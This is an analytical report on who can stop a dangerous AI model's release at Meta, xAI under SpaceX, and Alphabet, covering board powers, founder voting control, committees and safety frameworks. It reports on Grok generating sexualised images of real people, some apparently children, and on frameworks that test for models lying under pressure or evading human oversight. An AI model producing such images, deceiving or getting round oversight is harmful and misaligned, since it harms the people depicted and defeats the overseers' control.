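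If the Chief AI Officer keeps a complaint to himself, the directors may not learn of it, and a shareholder who sues them for failing to monitor the company will have trouble showing that they ignored it.

The directors could also learn about a model from its preparedness report. Meta promises to publish one for each major release, covering the tests, the safeguards and the internal process behind the decision. But it promises to do so only "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", so the report may come out on the same day as the model. Meta could still shut down a chatbot running on its own computers at that point, but nobody could recall copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

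### What changed from the 2025 version

In the framework's first edition, Meta promised that if a model reached the critical level and the risk could not be mitigated, "we will stop development". The same sentence in the new edition omits those words and commits Meta only to the measures in its table of risk levels.

The change is smaller than it looks because another passage in the new edition still restricts development. At the critical level, Meta will continue only after it has completed its risk assessments and shown that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. However, the new edition replaces an instruction to stop with a condition for continuing, and the table's wording ("acceptable levels") is looser than the passage's. The officers who assign the risk level would probably also judge whether the condition has been met.

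Meta's management can change the framework again without asking shareholders. The Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for updates, and the governance section doesn't require the board to approve them. A board member who objected to the removal of "we will stop development" would have had no formal vote on the change unless the board had asked for one.

### The committees that oversee AI

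In June 2025, Meta's board disbanded two committees, one that handled audit and risk and another that handled privacy and product compliance. It gave most of their work to a new audit and privacy committee and also set up a risk and strategy committee.

Meta assigns generative AI to the audit and privacy committee, as one item under "product compliance", rather than to the risk and strategy committee. The audit and privacy committee's three members also oversee the company's accounts, its outside auditor, tax, cybersecurity, the safety of young users, content moderation and the privacy programme. It met five times in the second half of 2025. The risk and strategy committee, which met twice in the same period, reviews Meta's priorities and new products and advises the board on balancing growth against risk. Neither committee's list of duties in the proxy statement mentions catastrophic risk,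 the safety framework or decisions to release a model.

The table lists the members of both committees after the May 2026 meeting, along with any ties to Meta or Zuckerberg disclosed in the proxy statement.

| Director | Committee | Background | Ties to Meta or Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nancy Killefer | Audit and privacy (chair) | Former McKinsey partner and US Treasury official | None listed |
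| Peggy Alford | Audit and privacy | Chief financial officer of eBay | eBay buys advertising from Meta; Alford was finance chief of Zuckerberg's philanthropic organisation from 2017 to 2019 |
| John Arnold | Both | Investor and philanthropist, former energy trader | None listed |
| Charles Songhurst | Risk and strategy (chair) | Technology investor, formerly at Microsoft | Sat on an advisory group to Meta in 2024 |
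| Marc Andreessen | Risk and strategy | Venture capitalist | His firm had a stake in WaveForms AI, which Meta bought in 2025 |
| Dana White | Risk and strategy | Head of the Ultimate Fighting Championship | His company buys advertising from Meta, which pays it under a sponsorship agreement |

The board considered most of these business ties and found that none of them interfered with the directors' judgement. That is easy to accept for the advertising, since many large companies buy it from Meta on standard terms. Alford's old job is a less clear case, because she worked directly for an organisation that Zuckerberg and his wife founded and now chairs the committee that chooses candidates for the board. The job falls outside the stock exchange's automatic exclusions because she left it in 2019 and it wasn't at Meta.

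Her committee has the sole authority to recommend nominees, and the board can't nominate anybody without its approval. The other three members are Elkann, Andrew Houston of Dropbox and Tony Xu of DoorDash. Houston and Xu each founded the company they run, as did Patrick Collison of Stripe, who joined Meta's board in 2025 after serving on the same advisory group as Songhurst. Meta lists Collison's understanding of how a founder-led company works among his qualifications. Directors like these may give Zuckerberg excellent advice about running such a company, but they are less obvious choices for telling a founder that he can't launch his product.

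Directors also have a modest financial reason to stay. Most receive $50,000 a year in cash and shares worth $375,000, plus extra for committee work. New directors get a further $1 million in shares, which they earn over about four years and lose if they leave early. The money probably matters little to a billionaire such as Collison, but more to directors without a fortune.

### How the board could overrule a release

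Robert Kimmitt, a former deputy Treasury secretary, holds the strongest position on Meta's board after Zuckerberg. As lead independent director, he can call a special meeting of the full board or of the independent directors alone, and he can add items to the agenda without Zuckerberg's agreement if he gives notice.

If Killefer's committee learned that the Chief AI Officer was about to release a model that safety staff had rated high risk and whose safeguards had failed, Kimmitt could call a board meeting. Zuckerberg would have one of twelve votes, and the other directors could use their ordinary legal authority to block the release, at least until he replaced them. Nobody outside the company knows whether Meta's board has ever discussed stopping a model.

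A voluntary agreement between AI companies and the White House may at least give Meta's directors a regular reason to discuss dangerous models. On 29 September 2026, Meta and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to internal risk reviews, outside audits and board oversight, according to IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026). Zuckerberg helped design the accord. He began thinking about the idea at a state dinner the week before the signing, according to a source quoted in Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (2026). He later sent a draft to other executives, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), which also notes that the accord has few details about how the checks will work.

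CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported some dates that the White House gave in December. Each company is to hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. Meta could give this review to its audit and privacy committee, whose members all count as independent already. The committee would probably see an auditor's findings on model safety, which the framework doesn't provide for. But it would review whether Meta had kept to the accord, and the published terms give it no power to stop a release.

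### Meta's directors under pressure

Outsiders can't see how the board handles model safety, but three disputes about other matters give some idea of how it behaves when Zuckerberg's interests differ from other shareholders'.

The first was the plan for non-voting shares in 2016. Zuckerberg had promised to give away nearly all his Facebook shares during his lifetime, and the new shares would have let him do so without losing control. Because the plan was mainly for his benefit, the board appointed a committee of three outside directors to negotiate with him for the other shareholders. One of them was Andreessen. According to court filings in the shareholders' lawsuit, he privately texted Zuckerberg during the negotiations to tell him how the committee was receiving his arguments and coach him on what to say. Facebook defended the committee's work as thorough and fair. The committee approved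 the plan, but the company dropped it days before the lawsuit was due to go to trial.

Directors normally talk to the chief executive, but Andreessen was helping Zuckerberg negotiate when his job was to negotiate against him. Meta still counts Andreessen as independent, and he sits on the risk and strategy committee. In this case the lawsuit, not the negotiating committee, protected the outside shareholders.

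The second dispute was about privacy. In 2018 the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Shareholders sued Zuckerberg and other current and former directors and officers, claiming that they had let the company violate an earlier privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator. The case led to a rare trial on the duty to monitor, which opened in Delaware in July 2025. The two sides settled on the second day, before Zuckerberg testified.

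The $190 million settlement is the second-largest on record for a claim of this type, according to a shareholder's statement that Meta reprinted in the proxy statement. The money belongs to Meta itself and is a small sum for the company, which had operating income of $83.3 billion in 2025, or $190 million roughly every 20 hours. The defendants denied wrongdoing, and because they settled, no judge decided whether the directors had failed in their duty.

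The privacy plaintiffs alleged that the company had broken a government order, and they still waited seven years for a trial. A suit over a dangerous model might lack that advantage. In 2019 the FTC replaced the order with a stricter one that sets conditions on who may sit on the audit and privacy committee. Nothing comparable yet covers Meta's decisions about dangerous models.

The directors resisted more in the third dispute. Late in 2025 Meta's managers and board concluded that the company needed a lot more money for AI, and that it could raise some of it by creating a new class of shares. Zuckerberg agreed, but he wanted neither the new shares nor his own future sales to reduce his voting power. The directors objected that it would be unfair to let him sell shares while his control stayed fixed, as Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Meta deal explained* reports from a company filing in autumn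 2026.

The talks stalled over the summer. Zuckerberg's representatives repeatedly raised a large new pay package in shares. He cited a proposed wealth tax in California as a reason he might have to sell stock, and talked several times about leaving the state, which worried directors who thought his departure would hurt the company. By early September, the three directors leading the negotiations were discussing what to do if he refused to compromise, including resigning. Zuckerberg then told a group of directors over dinner that he would put his Palo Alto house up for sale four days later. This pushed the directors to move faster, and by mid-September the two sides had mostly agreed.

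Under the compromise, Zuckerberg will stay a California resident for eight years, with some exceptions. The directors had wanted to stop him from selling shares while keeping control, but the agreement lets him sell a limited portion without losing voting power, and more the longer he stays at Meta.

The directors had leverage because Zuckerberg needed them to create a new class of shares. That normally requires a change to the company's charter, which under Delaware law the board must propose before shareholders can vote on it. Zuckerberg had enough votes to pass the proposal, but he couldn't put it forward without the board's agreement unless he replaced the board first, and doing that in the middle of a negotiation about his own shares would have invited another lawsuit. By contrast, releasing a model normally needs no board resolution, so directors who opposed a release would have to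 take the initiative, and quickly.

The filing is Meta's own account, and the company has good reason to portray its directors as tough negotiators after what came out about the 2016 committee. In the filing, though, directors consider resigning and then hurry to settle because the founder is selling his house, which isn't especially flattering to them. The earlier estimate is now out of date, because the deal may let Zuckerberg sell more than 110 million shares and keep his majority.

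## Who decides at xAI, and can SpaceX's board overrule Elon Musk?

None of the safety frameworks xAI has published since August 2025 names the person who approves its models. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, where Elon Musk is chief executive and chairman and holds 82.3% of the shareholder votes. SpaceX's directors could vote to stop a release, but they can't dismiss Musk, and he can dismiss all of them without calling a meeting.

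### From private company to SpaceX subsidiary

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider the public good as well as profit. A state filing that spring listed him as its only director. By May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public mission, xAI had given up the status without announcing it. CNBC reported the change from state records more than a year later.

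Benefit corporation status was weak protection, because normally only shareholders and directors can enforce it, and Musk controlled xAI. But it gave directors a legal reason to consider harm to people outside the company. In the earlier example of a model with $10 billion of profit and $25 billion of expected damage, a benefit corporation's directors could have weighed all of the damage, not only the part that fell on shareholders.

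xAI bought the social network X on 28 March 2025. Musk then served as president, treasurer and chief executive of the combined company and sat on its board, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft of the document that SpaceX gave to investors before its stock-market listing. Nevada makes private companies file their directors' names each year, but not the directors' ties to the founder, so outsiders had little way to judge whether anybody on xAI's board could resist him.

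SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's accounts treat the purchase as a deal between companies under common control, because Musk controlled both. xAI is now a limited liability company, xAI LLC, which does not need to have a board. If it has one, SpaceX can presumably replace it, so SpaceX's board is the one that matters.

More is known about SpaceX's board because the company had to describe it before listing its shares in June 2026. Six of the eight directors, including Musk, had served since 2015 or earlier. The other two joined in February 2026, the month SpaceX bought xAI.

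### Musk's share of the votes

Reports before the listing put Musk's voting power between 79% and 85%. In April, The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) reported that he held roughly 79% of the votes with about 42% of the equity. investingLive (2026) reported 85.1%, based on the first public filing in May. That figure included 350 million shares Musk had options to buy but hadn't bought, and left out the new shares SpaceX was about to sell. By June, Fortune (2026) was reporting 82.4%.

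The figure in the final prospectus is also 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks running the sale used their right to buy extra shares, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026), a blog post that summarises the filing. SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026) confirmed on 15 June that the banks bought all of the extra shares, so the final figure is 82.3%.

The share counts in the draft prospectus give the same result. Musk has 849 million Class A shares with one vote each and 5,219 million Class B shares with ten votes each. Together they make up about 46% of the company's shares and carry 53.0 billion of its 64.4 billion votes.

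Musk's total includes 1.3 billion Class B shares that he can already vote but will keep only if he meets performance targets and other conditions. SpaceX's board granted him an award of this kind in January 2026, five months before the public could buy shares. Without the conditional shares, he would still have about 78% of the votes.

### Control that survives selling the shares

SpaceX's charter gives Musk control in two ways. Each Class B share carries the usual ten votes, and Class B holders can elect 51% of the directors on their own for as long as a single Class B share exists. The Council of Institutional Investors wrote to the company about both provisions shortly before the listing (CII, 2026).

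Class B shareholders elect 51% of the board, which the charter rounds up to five of the eight seats. Musk has 91.6% of the Class B shares, so he decides who fills those five. All shareholders vote together on the other three, and Musk has most of those votes too.

The second route would matter if Musk sold most of his stake. Suppose he sold all his Class A shares and then began selling Class B shares, which would normally become one-vote shares when sold. He would lose his majority of the votes once he held about 12% of all shares. At an ordinary dual-class company, that would end his guaranteed control.

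At SpaceX, Musk would lose only the certainty of choosing three directors. He would still elect the other five as long as he held more Class B shares than all the other holders combined. Those holders own about 477 million, so he could cut his stake to roughly 3.6% of the company and still choose most of its board. If they sold their Class B shares first, he could go lower.

The same clause defeats the tactic of diluting the controller with new voting shares, which CBS's directors tried against the Redstone family. SpaceX's charter allows it to issue about 28.7 billion more Class A shares. Even if the board issued all of them to other people, Musk would still have 57% of the votes, and the five Class B seats would be unaffected. New Class B shares can go only to Musk, his family and certain entities the charter permits.

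In theory, the directors have one way to weaken Musk's voting control, because the board can create preferred shares and decide what votes they carry. However, stock exchange rules generally require a shareholder vote before a company issues shares equal to 20% or more of its voting power, and Musk would win that vote. He could also replace the directors as soon as he heard about the plan.

Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive of SpaceX, so the board can't dismiss him. Meta's board could dismiss Mark Zuckerberg as chief executive, but only until he replaced the directors.

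### SpaceX's directors

SpaceX is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, so it doesn't need a majority of independent directors. But its board found that five of its eight members were independent: Ira Ehrenpreis, Randy Glein, Donald Harrison, Steve Jurvetson and Luke Nosek. The table lists the seven directors other than Musk, with ties that SpaceX disclosed.

| Director | Who elects the seat | Background | Ties to Musk or his companies |
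|---|---|---|---|
| Gwynne Shotwell | Class B | President of SpaceX | Works for Musk, who has set her salary |
| Antonio Gracias | Class B | Head of the investment firm Valor | Tesla director from 2007 to 2021; on the boards of two other Musk companies; Valor leases computing equipment to xAI |
| Donald Harrison | Class B | Senior executive at Google | Google has invested in SpaceX and competes with xAI |
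| Luke Nosek | Class B | Venture capitalist; former director of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory | Co-founded PayPal, as did Musk |
| Ira Ehrenpreis | All shares | Venture capitalist | Tesla director |
| Randy Glein | All shares | Venture capitalist | His firm has invested in SpaceX |
| Steve Jurvetson | All shares | Venture capitalist | Tesla director from 2009 to 2020 |

Gracias has the largest financial tie. xAI's subsidiaries have agreed to pay his firm about $20.2 billion over the life of three equipment leases, and they paid $1.9 billion of it in the first four months of 2026. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. Harrison knows the AI industry well, but he works for one of xAI's main rivals and may have to stay out of detailed discussions about xAI's models.

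Neither of the board's two committees has AI safety among its listed duties. The audit committee covers the accounts and legal compliance. It began with two members, Glein and Jurvetson, while SpaceX looked for a third. The other committee covers pay and nominations. SpaceX writes that the board oversees the most significant risks while management is "principally tasked" with assessing and handling them.

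Suppose xAI's staff found that a new version of Grok, its main AI model, would help someone make a pathogen, and Musk wanted to release it anyway. The five independent directors could outvote Musk, Shotwell and Gracias and order xAI to wait. Musk could then sign a written consent removing Harrison and Nosek, who hold Class B seats, and appoint two replacements. If the replacements agreed with him, the board would reverse the order by five votes to three. Musk could also remove the other three independent directors.

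### What a judge found about Musk's directors at Tesla

A court has already considered whether two of SpaceX's directors could negotiate with Musk at arm's length. In 2018 Tesla's board granted him share options worth up to $55.8 billion. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, sued, and Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Delaware Court of Chancery cancelled the grant in January 2024.

Musk owned only about 22% of Tesla, but McCormick found that he controlled the pay decision, partly because of his hold over the people who were supposed to bargain with him. Ehrenpreis, who chaired the pay committee, had known him for 15 years. Gracias had done business with him for over 20 years and regularly went on holiday with Musk's family. McCormick found little sign that the committee had bargained with Musk over the size of the package. She also found that Tesla had misled shareholders by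 describing key directors as independent, so the shareholders' vote for the package didn't make it valid.

In June 2024 Tesla's shareholders approved the package again, but McCormick refused to restore it. The Delaware Supreme Court restored it in December 2025, holding that cancelling the options was the wrong remedy because it left Musk unpaid for six years of work. It awarded Tornetta one dollar in damages. The justices differed on whether Musk and the directors had breached their duties, and left the question undecided. McCormick's account of the directors' ties is still the fullest on record.

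Ehrenpreis and Gracias are now two of the three members of SpaceX's pay and nominations committee, which recommends board candidates, and Ehrenpreis is again the chair. Gracias isn't independent, so Nasdaq's ordinary rules would bar him from the committee, but SpaceX uses its exemption as a controlled company. A judge doubted that these two directors could stand up to Musk over his pay. They would probably find it harder to oppose him over a dangerous model, because they would have to rely on other people's technical judgement against his.

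In January 2024, when Musk lacked majority control of Tesla, he wrote publicly that he would prefer to build AI products outside the company unless he had about 25% of its votes. He could make a similar threat at SpaceX, but he has little need to because he holds 82.3% of the votes there.

### Taking SpaceX's directors to court

SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, soon after McCormick's first ruling. Like Delaware law, Texas law puts the board in charge of a company's business, but Texas judges aren't bound by the Delaware decisions on controlling shareholders. The specialist Texas Business Court, which SpaceX has chosen for disputes with its shareholders, opened only in September 2024, so it has few precedents on founders who override their boards.

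A shareholder would need enough shares to sue the directors for ignoring a safety warning. SpaceX warns investors about a minimum holding for suits on the company's behalf, and Texas law lets a listed company set that minimum as high as 3% of its shares. At the listing price of $135, 3% of SpaceX would cost about $53 billion. Tornetta could not have sued with his nine shares under such a rule.

The shareholder would then have to overcome a legal presumption that the directors acted properly. At a listed Texas company, this generally requires proof of fraud, deliberate misconduct, an act outside the company's powers or a knowing violation of the law. In Delaware, conscious neglect of duty is enough. It is unclear whether a Texas judge would treat that as deliberate misconduct.

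If a court refuses to send a dispute to the Business Court, SpaceX's bylaws require arbitration in Houston. This covers claims under federal securities law and claims against directors. When more than three claims arise from the same conduct within three years, the arbitrators hear the first and put the rest on hold. Arbitration hearings are usually private, so a safety dispute that went to arbitration might never produce published findings like McCormick's.

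Shareholders will also find it harder to raise safety at the annual meeting. To put a proposal on the ballot, an investor must have held at least $1 million or 3% of the voting shares for six months, and must solicit support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. Everyone except Musk holds a combined 17.7%, so the investor would have to ask Musk for his vote, which he is free to refuse. Musk can avoid these requirements for his own proposals by acting by written consent.

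### Who approves a model at xAI

xAI has rewritten its safety framework twice since August 2025. The first rewrite responded to a California law on advanced AI, and the second borrowed the structure of a European Union code of practice. The table compares the three versions.

| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who handles risks | Unnamed "risk owners" | Risk owners, who also carry out audits | Risk owners, mentioned only under incident reporting |
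| Condition for release | xAI will "balance various factors" | The same, plus a review of test results | Risks must be "determined to be acceptable" |
| Published numerical limits | Two | Two | None |
| Who approves | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Role of the board | None stated | None stated | None stated |

The August version of xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) makes staff called risk owners responsible for reducing particular risks. xAI didn't say who they were or whether they could stop a release. It also allowed that a model's benefits might outweigh the risks shown by a particular test, for example if a model that is good at cyberattacks could help trusted defenders. This is sensible, but xAI didn't specify who would weigh the benefits against the risks.

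xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the December version, made the risk owners responsible for periodic audits as well. The people who manage the risks would thus check whether they had followed the rules for managing them. xAI doesn't mention sending the results to SpaceX's or anyone else's directors.

xAI promises in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) to develop, release or use a model only if the model's risks "are determined to be acceptable". It doesn't say who determines this, whereas Meta's framework names the officer who decides. In the two-sentence governance section, xAI writes that it has internal structures designed to comply with the law and carry out the framework, including risk management and legal and compliance reviews.

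The June version is stricter in some ways. It applies to development as well as release, and xAI no longer says that a model's benefits could outweigh its risks. It now also covers models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

But xAI removed the only figures that an outsider could have checked. The earlier versions required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure, which was a very generous limit. The June version mentions thresholds and risk tiers but gives no values for them.

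This would weaken a shareholder lawsuit that relied on a breach of the framework. Releasing a model that failed a published limit would be an obvious breach, but if somebody at xAI finds a risk acceptable, the company has arguably kept its promise, however bad the judgement was.

xAI may have told European regulators more than it tells the public. It signed the safety chapter of the EU code in 2025, and that chapter asks developers to make somebody responsible for overseeing the risks, such as a committee of the board. Developers give the EU's AI Office their full framework and can publish a shorter one. An unpublished version could therefore name an approver, and perhaps give SpaceX's board a role.

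xAI also now promises less to staff who disagree with a release. In both 2025 versions of the framework, it promised that employees could report breaches anonymously and would be protected from retaliation. The June version mentions only "employee escalation", as one of several ways the company might learn of an incident. California law still protects some staff who report catastrophic risks.

### Grok's images of real people

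In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok posted the results publicly, often in reply to the person in the photograph. Some of the pictures appeared to show children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days.

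Musk's own posts are the strongest evidence of how he reacted. Early on, he replied with laughing emojis to altered pictures of famous people in bikinis, including one of himself. On 3 January he warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 14 January he wrote that he did not know of any naked images of minors made by Grok.

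The evidence about what Musk did inside the company is weaker. CNN reported, from a single unnamed source, that he told staff at a meeting before the scandal that he was unhappy about restrictions on Grok's image generator. Around the same time, three members of xAI's small safety team announced they were leaving. In February the *Washington Post* reported, based partly on accounts from former employees, that xAI had loosened its limits on sexual material as Musk pushed to make Grok more popular. The two reports are consistent, but neither establishes that he personally approved the feature.

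xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers on 9 January. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Britain's online safety regulator opened an investigation. On 14 January, the day California's attorney general announced another, X said that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The order of events suggests that governments had more influence than anybody in xAI's boardroom.

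There is no public record of xAI's directors taking any action. They may have discussed the images, but xAI was still a private company and didn't have to disclose board disputes. The scandal didn't deter investors. On 6 January, in the middle of it, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, and SpaceX bought the company less than three weeks after X changed the rules.

The episode is an imperfect guide to how xAI would handle a model that could help with a biological attack, because xAI's framework at the time covered mass violence and loss of control but not sexualised images. However, xAI wrote in that framework, which it updated on 30 December while the images were spreading, that Grok's presence on X helped it spot risks and respond rapidly. The images were appearing publicly on X, and xAI took more than two weeks to stop the edits.

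SpaceX is now a listed company, so a director who objected to a similar decision today could force it to disclose the dispute by resigning. xAI's directors did not have that option in January.

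## Who decides at Google, and what power do Alphabet's founders hold?

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google in 1998, together hold 52.7% of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Neither has a majority alone and neither is chief executive, so Alphabet's directors are less exposed to one founder's control than Meta's or SpaceX's. A forum inside Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves new models. Google's safety framework doesn't mention the forum or Alphabet's board.

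### One majority, two founders

Alphabet has three classes of shares. The table gives the counts for April 2026, from Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) and an analysis of the company's filings, *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026).

| Class | Votes per share | Shares (millions) | Portion of all shares | Portion of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
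| A (public) | 1 | 5,824 | 48.1% | 41.1% |
| B (mostly founders) | 10 | 836 | 6.9% | 58.9% |
| C (public and staff) | 0 | 5,456 | 45.0% | 0% |

Alphabet pays its staff in Class C shares, so it can hand out stock every year without reducing the founders' share of the votes. Shareholders approved another 200 million Class C shares for staff in June 2026.

Page has 389.1 million Class B shares, with 27.4% of the votes, and Brin has 358.9 million, with 25.3%. Together they own about 11% of the shares that can vote. Alphabet's ownership table leaves out Class C shares, so it doesn't show the founders' total stake in the company.

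The founders' voting majority is smaller than Mark Zuckerberg's at Meta. Based on the April figures, they would lose it if they converted and sold about 71 million Class B shares between them, less than a tenth of their holding. They could sell more before losing it if Alphabet bought back Class A shares or if other Class B holders sold theirs.

The majority also depends on the founders agreeing. The ownership table lists them separately and shows no agreement to vote together. If only one of them wanted to remove a director, which takes a majority of all the votes, Page would need about 48% of the other shareholders' votes and Brin would need about 52%. Outside shareholders, who can't win any vote at Meta or SpaceX, would decide the matter.

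Unlike in the earlier invented company with two founders, neither Page nor Brin could take sole control by waiting for the other to sell. If Page sold everything, Brin's share of the votes would rise only to about 34%, though that might still be enough to win most shareholder votes in practice.

Alphabet also warns in its annual reports that shareholders can't act by written consent. Page and Brin could therefore remove directors only at a shareholders' meeting, which under Delaware law needs at least ten days' notice. Elon Musk can remove SpaceX's directors by signing a written consent, without a meeting.

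### A chief executive with almost no votes

Sundar Pichai became Alphabet's chief executive in December 2019, when Page gave up the post. Pichai has 227,560 Class A shares, which carry about 0.002% of the votes. The board's chair is John Hennessy, a computer scientist and former president of Stanford University. If the board overruled Pichai on an AI model, he could replace the directors only with the support of both founders, or of one founder and many outside shareholders.

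Alphabet counts seven of its ten directors as independent. The other three are Page, Brin and Pichai.

| Independent director | On the board since | Committees | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Hennessy | 2004 | Nominations and governance (chair) | Former president of Stanford |
| Frances Arnold | 2019 | Nominations and governance | Chemical engineer at Caltech |
| Martin Chávez | 2022 | Audit; risk and compliance | Partner at the investment firm Sixth Street |
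| John Doerr | 1999 | Pay | Chair of the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins |
| Roger Ferguson | 2016 | Audit (chair); risk and compliance (chair) | Chief investment officer of Red Cell Partners |
| Ram Shriram | 1998 | Pay | Head of the investment firm Sherpalo Ventures |
| Robin Washington | 2019 | Pay (chair); audit; risk and compliance | President and finance chief of Salesforce |

Doerr and Shriram have sat on the board with the founders for more than 25 years. Doerr controls 1.6% of the votes, and funds linked to his firm invest in some of the same private companies as Alphabet, including its self-driving car business, Waymo. Hennessy holds a Stanford post named after the Shriram family. These ties don't disqualify any of the three under the exchange's rules, and they are weaker than several SpaceX directors' ties to Musk.

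Alphabet set up the risk and compliance committee in October 2025, with the same three members as the audit committee. It met once that year. It covers legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, and it can investigate whatever it thinks necessary, with access to all the company's records and employees. It can also hire outside experts without management's consent. Ferguson's committee could question safety staff directly about a model that worried them, but he would first have to hear of their concern.

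Page chairs a separate executive committee, whose only other members are Brin and Pichai. It held no meetings in 2025.

### Brin and Gemini

Brin has more influence over Google's AI work than his title suggests. He returned to regular work at Google in 2023 to help build Gemini, its main family of AI models, and the first Gemini technical report lists him as a contributor. At Google's developer conference in May 2025, he said he was in the office nearly every day.

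In February 2025 the press obtained a memo from Brin to the Gemini staff. He recommended working about 60 hours a week and wrote that the final race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work) had begun. He also complained that Google was building "nanny products" and should trust its users more. He probably meant chatbots that refuse harmless requests, not safeguards against biological weapons. But an engineer who wanted stricter limits on a model would have known that one of the company's two largest voters thought its products were already too restrictive.

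This makes Alphabet more like Meta than the organisation chart implies. Pichai is the chief executive, but an employee who objects to a Gemini release could end up arguing with Brin, who sits on the board and holds a quarter of the votes. Brin's formal power is still limited. The proxy statement lists no executive post for him, and to remove a director he would need Page's votes or roughly half of those held by everyone else.

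### What shareholders asked for in June 2026

At Alphabet's annual meeting on 5 June 2026, shareholders voted on ten proposals from investors. The board opposed all ten, and all failed. In one, investors asked for a plan to give every share one vote, like the proposal at Meta. In another, investors asked the board to add oversight of AI to the audit committee's charter, which sets out the committee's duties.

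The table shows the vote counts from Alphabet's regulatory filing, as reported in *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, and that analysis's estimates of how the vote would have gone without Class B shares.

| Proposal | For (millions) | Against (millions) | Support among all votes | Estimated support without Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give every share one vote | 3,847 | 8,503 | 31.1% | 95.9% |
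| Report on the use of data in AI | 1,511 | 10,807 | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Assess false information from AI | 1,146 | 11,180 | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Add AI oversight to the audit committee's charter | 461 | 11,863 | 3.7% | 11.5% |

The estimates use the same subtraction as those for Meta. The analysis calls this method conservative, but for shareholder proposals it gives the highest possible figure. If some Class B holders abstained or voted for equal voting, more of the opposition came from Class A, and outside support was lower. A more cautious estimate subtracts only the founders' votes, assuming both voted against. It puts support among the remaining votes at 79% for equal voting and 9% for the audit committee proposal.

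Support for equal voting has barely changed. Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023) lists 3,943 million votes for a similar proposal and 8,867 million against, or 30.7% support. The proposal can't pass without Class B votes, because Class A shares carry only 41.1% of the total votes.

The board's main argument against equal voting was that the share structure protects the company from short-term pressure and lets managers take calculated risks on large projects, such as AI. It added that an independent chair and independent committees hold management to account, and that Page and Brin "continue to deeply oversee the company's strategy" as directors. But the founders' votes also elect the independent directors, which weakens the argument about accountability.

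A Canadian church pension plan and other investors made the proposal on AI oversight, mainly out of concern for human rights. They complained that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committee charters in October 2025, and noted that Microsoft, Cisco and others had given AI oversight to a board committee. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests that the proposal had already prompted Alphabet to create its risk and compliance committee. That is unlikely, because the proposal criticises the October charter changes, and Alphabet created the committee that same month.

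Alphabet opposed it, arguing that the full board already discusses AI strategy regularly and that this is better than leaving the subject to one committee. It said the risk and compliance committee deals with AI risks "as needed", and that broad charters let the committees adapt as risks change. The board also cited its directors' technical expertise and Google's published reports on AI.

The first reason is fair, because AI affects almost everything Google does. But a full board that discusses AI as strategy may spend most of its time on products and data centres. No committee has a standing duty to ask whether a particular model is too dangerous to release, and under the "as needed" wording somebody else has to raise the question.

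The low vote doesn't show that outside shareholders trust the board on everything. By the same estimation method, most of them did not support Alphabet's executive pay, and only 54% backed Hennessy. They may have thought changing a charter would make little difference. The proposal would have required the audit committee to review AI policies but given it no power to stop a model.

### Who can block a release under Google's framework

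Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April 2026. It covers misuse of models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, for cyberattacks, and for large-scale manipulation. It also covers models that could greatly speed up AI research or undermine human control.

For most of these risks, Google sets a "critical capability level", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Version 3.1 also introduced two lower "tracked" levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. One applies to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other to models that might be able to get around basic human oversight.

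Google tests a new frontier model against these levels before first releasing it outside the company. If the model reaches one, staff add safeguards and assess the remaining risk. At a critical level they must also write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. The decision then passes to what Google calls "the appropriate governance function", which has four jobs:

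- **Public releases:** Google can release a model that has reached a level only after the function finds the remaining risk acceptable.
- **Risky internal uses:** the same rule applies inside Google when a model has reached a level for AI research or evading oversight, and staff want to use it for something like automating AI research.
- **Small releases:** the function can let Google skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, for example to a few trusted testers.
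- **Changes after release:** the function reviews any important change to a safety case.

On paper, somebody at Google can block a release by declining to approve it, but the framework doesn't identify that person or group. Google writes in the framework's one short paragraph on governance that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". It also mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures", but not who receives an escalated case.

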